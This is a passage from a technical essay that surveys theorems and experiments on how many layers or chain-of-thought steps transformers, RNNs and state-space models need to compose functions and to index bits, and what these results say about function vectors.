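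Masking also doesn't always force a model to use one layer per function. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) covers a task that repeats the step of an induction head $k$ times. A masked transformer with one head per layer can solve it in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is five layers for eight steps. The proof that depth has to grow with $\log k$ relies on an unproven conjecture. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), proving a minimum depth for transformers with several layers remains hard without restricting the attention patterns or making the task more complex, as Chen and colleagues did.

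### Writing out the steps

The depth limits apply to a single forward pass, in which the model has to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate results, each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. To apply the five-entry table four times, it can write 3, 2, 5 and 4, looking up one entry each time. Chen and colleagues show that a small one-layer transformer can solve their task this way with $k$ written steps, but a small $k$-layer model fails without them.

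Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) proved in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* that a single-layer transformer needs exactly $t$ chain-of-thought steps for $t$-fold composition, for any fixed number of heads, once the table is large enough. Their result needs no assumption about width or precision, but it assumes *hard attention*, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which averages over many positions.

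Peng and colleagues have a weaker result for softmax attention. They showed that a single layer may need a number of written steps proportional to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ to compose a chain of functions. The chain in their proof contains $\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ functions, so with GPT-J's dimensions, a table would need about 650 million entries for the chain to contain even one function.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an abstract model that limits how much information can pass between parts of the prompt. One written token per step is enough in this model, even if it can attend to only one table entry at a time.

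These results describe the resources a long chain requires, not a limit on what a model can do. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers with enough written steps can simulate any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the input. A model with several layers may also apply more than one function between written tokens. We therefore can't use the theorems on composition in a single pass to predict where a reasoning model will fail, since it can divide the chain into parts short enough for its layers.

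### Whether the table or the input comes first

The newest of these results is also about evaluation, and it compares different kinds of network. *Indexing: the Beginning and the End* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, July 2026) restricts the task to functions whose only values are 0 and 1. The prompt contains $n$ bits and an index $i$, placed either before or after all the bits, and the network has to output the $i$-th bit.

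The paper covers four kinds of network. Softmax transformers are the standard kind. Linear-attention transformers can add up the contributions of earlier tokens in advance. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. State-space models (SSMs), such as Mamba, do the same, but each new state is a linear function of the previous one. The table shows the smallest number of layers that can solve the task if the number of parameters grows more slowly than any power of $n$:

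| Network | Index first | Index last |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer, masked or full | 2 | 1 |
| Linear-attention transformer, full | 2 | 2 |
| Linear-attention transformer, masked | 2 | No fixed number is enough |
| SSM | 2 | No fixed number is enough |
| RNN | 1 | No fixed number is enough |

When the index comes last, the network might need any of the bits it has already read. An RNN can store them only in its state, which is too small to hold them all if $n$ is large. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia generalise this with a measure they call *causal complexity*. Roughly, it is the smallest size to which a layer can compress everything before a position and still compute the output there easily. It is low for small RNNs, SSMs and masked linear attention, but high for softmax attention, which compares the index with every earlier position separately.

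When the index comes first, an RNN can keep it in its state and store the right bit on reaching it. A single softmax layer fails because it must produce the answer at an end token that doesn't contain the index, as in the question about Einstein. With two layers, the first can send the index to every position so that the model can mark the $i$-th bit, and the second can retrieve the marked bit.

The impossibility results don't depend on precision or on unproven conjectures, but they assume that the network is small compared with $n$ and that its number of layers stays fixed as $n$ grows. The result for SSMs also leaves out a normalisation layer that Mamba can include. For softmax transformers, the paper proves a limit only for a single layer. Proving one for several layers with infinite precision remains an open problem, even with masking.

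The researchers also trained small networks on up to 64 bits and counted a run as successful if it reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples. Of the 160 runs with architectures that can solve the task in theory, 158 succeeded. The other architectures succeeded in 70 of 75 runs with 8 bits, 51 with 16, 13 with 32 and none with 64. These results agree well with the theory, but the theorems don't require failure at 64 bits. By the paper's formulas, a masked linear-attention layer of the size they trained can pass on more than 100 numbers, which should be enough to hold 64 bits. Some of the failures may therefore come from training, and the researchers warn that a failed run is not evidence of impossibility.

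*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) gives a less extreme limit on composition in SSMs than the one for masked transformers. Its proof replaces the layers with $L$ rounds of messages. For chains of $K \geq L+3$ functions where $K-L$ is odd, the message size must grow at least in proportion to $N/((L+1)K^2)$, where $N$ is the number of entries in each table. For fixed $K$ and $L$, the required capacity therefore grows at least linearly with table size.

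### From tables to function vectors

In nearly all of these theorems, the function is a table in the prompt, so a model can evaluate it by finding one token and copying another, without representing the whole function as a vector. A function vector is useful when the prompt only indicates which function to apply and the weights contain the mapping.

The communication argument shows how large this difference is. Faye has to send her whole table because Xavier knows nothing about it beforehand. Peng and colleagues point out that their error bound assumes a random table. For more predictable functions, the entropy of $f$, its uncertainty in bits, would replace $n \log n$. A function that the model learned in training is fixed before the prompt arrives. If Xavier already had 1,000 functions, Faye would only have to tell him which one to use, which takes about 10 bits, compared with more than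 65,000 for a random table with 5,300 entries.

These numbers are consistent with the view that function vectors are references, but they don't prove that models use references. The theorems limit how much information can pass between positions, whatever the vectors represent, so the same limits would apply to a model that stored functions as ordinary directions or only as circuits. The theorems therefore neither confirm nor refute that functions are distinct objects inside a transformer.

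These theorems also can't explain the compositionality gap that Khandelwal and Pavlick measured, because two layers are enough to compose two tables and the models they tested have many more layers. Peng and colleagues nonetheless present their theorem as a possible root cause of false answers, such as a wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) comes closer to learned functions. Its task alternates between $k$ permutations given in the prompt and $k$ hidden ones that are the same in every prompt. When $k$ is a power of two, a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can solve it. In the proof, the hidden permutations are part of the first layer's attention weights, which make each position attend directly to the position its hidden permutation specifies, so no activation represents the permutation. But like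 Exoo and colleagues' adder, the model in the proof never has to select between functions stored in its weights.

A theorem about representation would need a task that requires this choice. The function-composition task in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* would be a better starting point, since it uses the same library of functions throughout training and testing. The theorem would have to show that any model below a certain size that solves such a task must have an activation that identifies the function, whatever the argument is. It would also have to show that this activation has a property that the activation for a primitive concept such as Paris lacks. Constructing one model with these properties would not be enough, because training might find a different solution.

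Part of this is easy to prove for RNNs, using the same reasoning as in the indexing results. Suppose examples of a function come first and the argument comes last. When the argument arrives, the network's state is all that remains of the examples. If two functions led to the same state, the network would give the same answer for both, so it must have a different state for every function it can apply correctly.

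A softmax transformer doesn't have to condense the examples in this way, so the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues found seem to form because training favours them. Even for RNNs, the argument doesn't distinguish functions from primitive concepts, because an RNN also needs different states to record whether the input was "Paris" or "blue".
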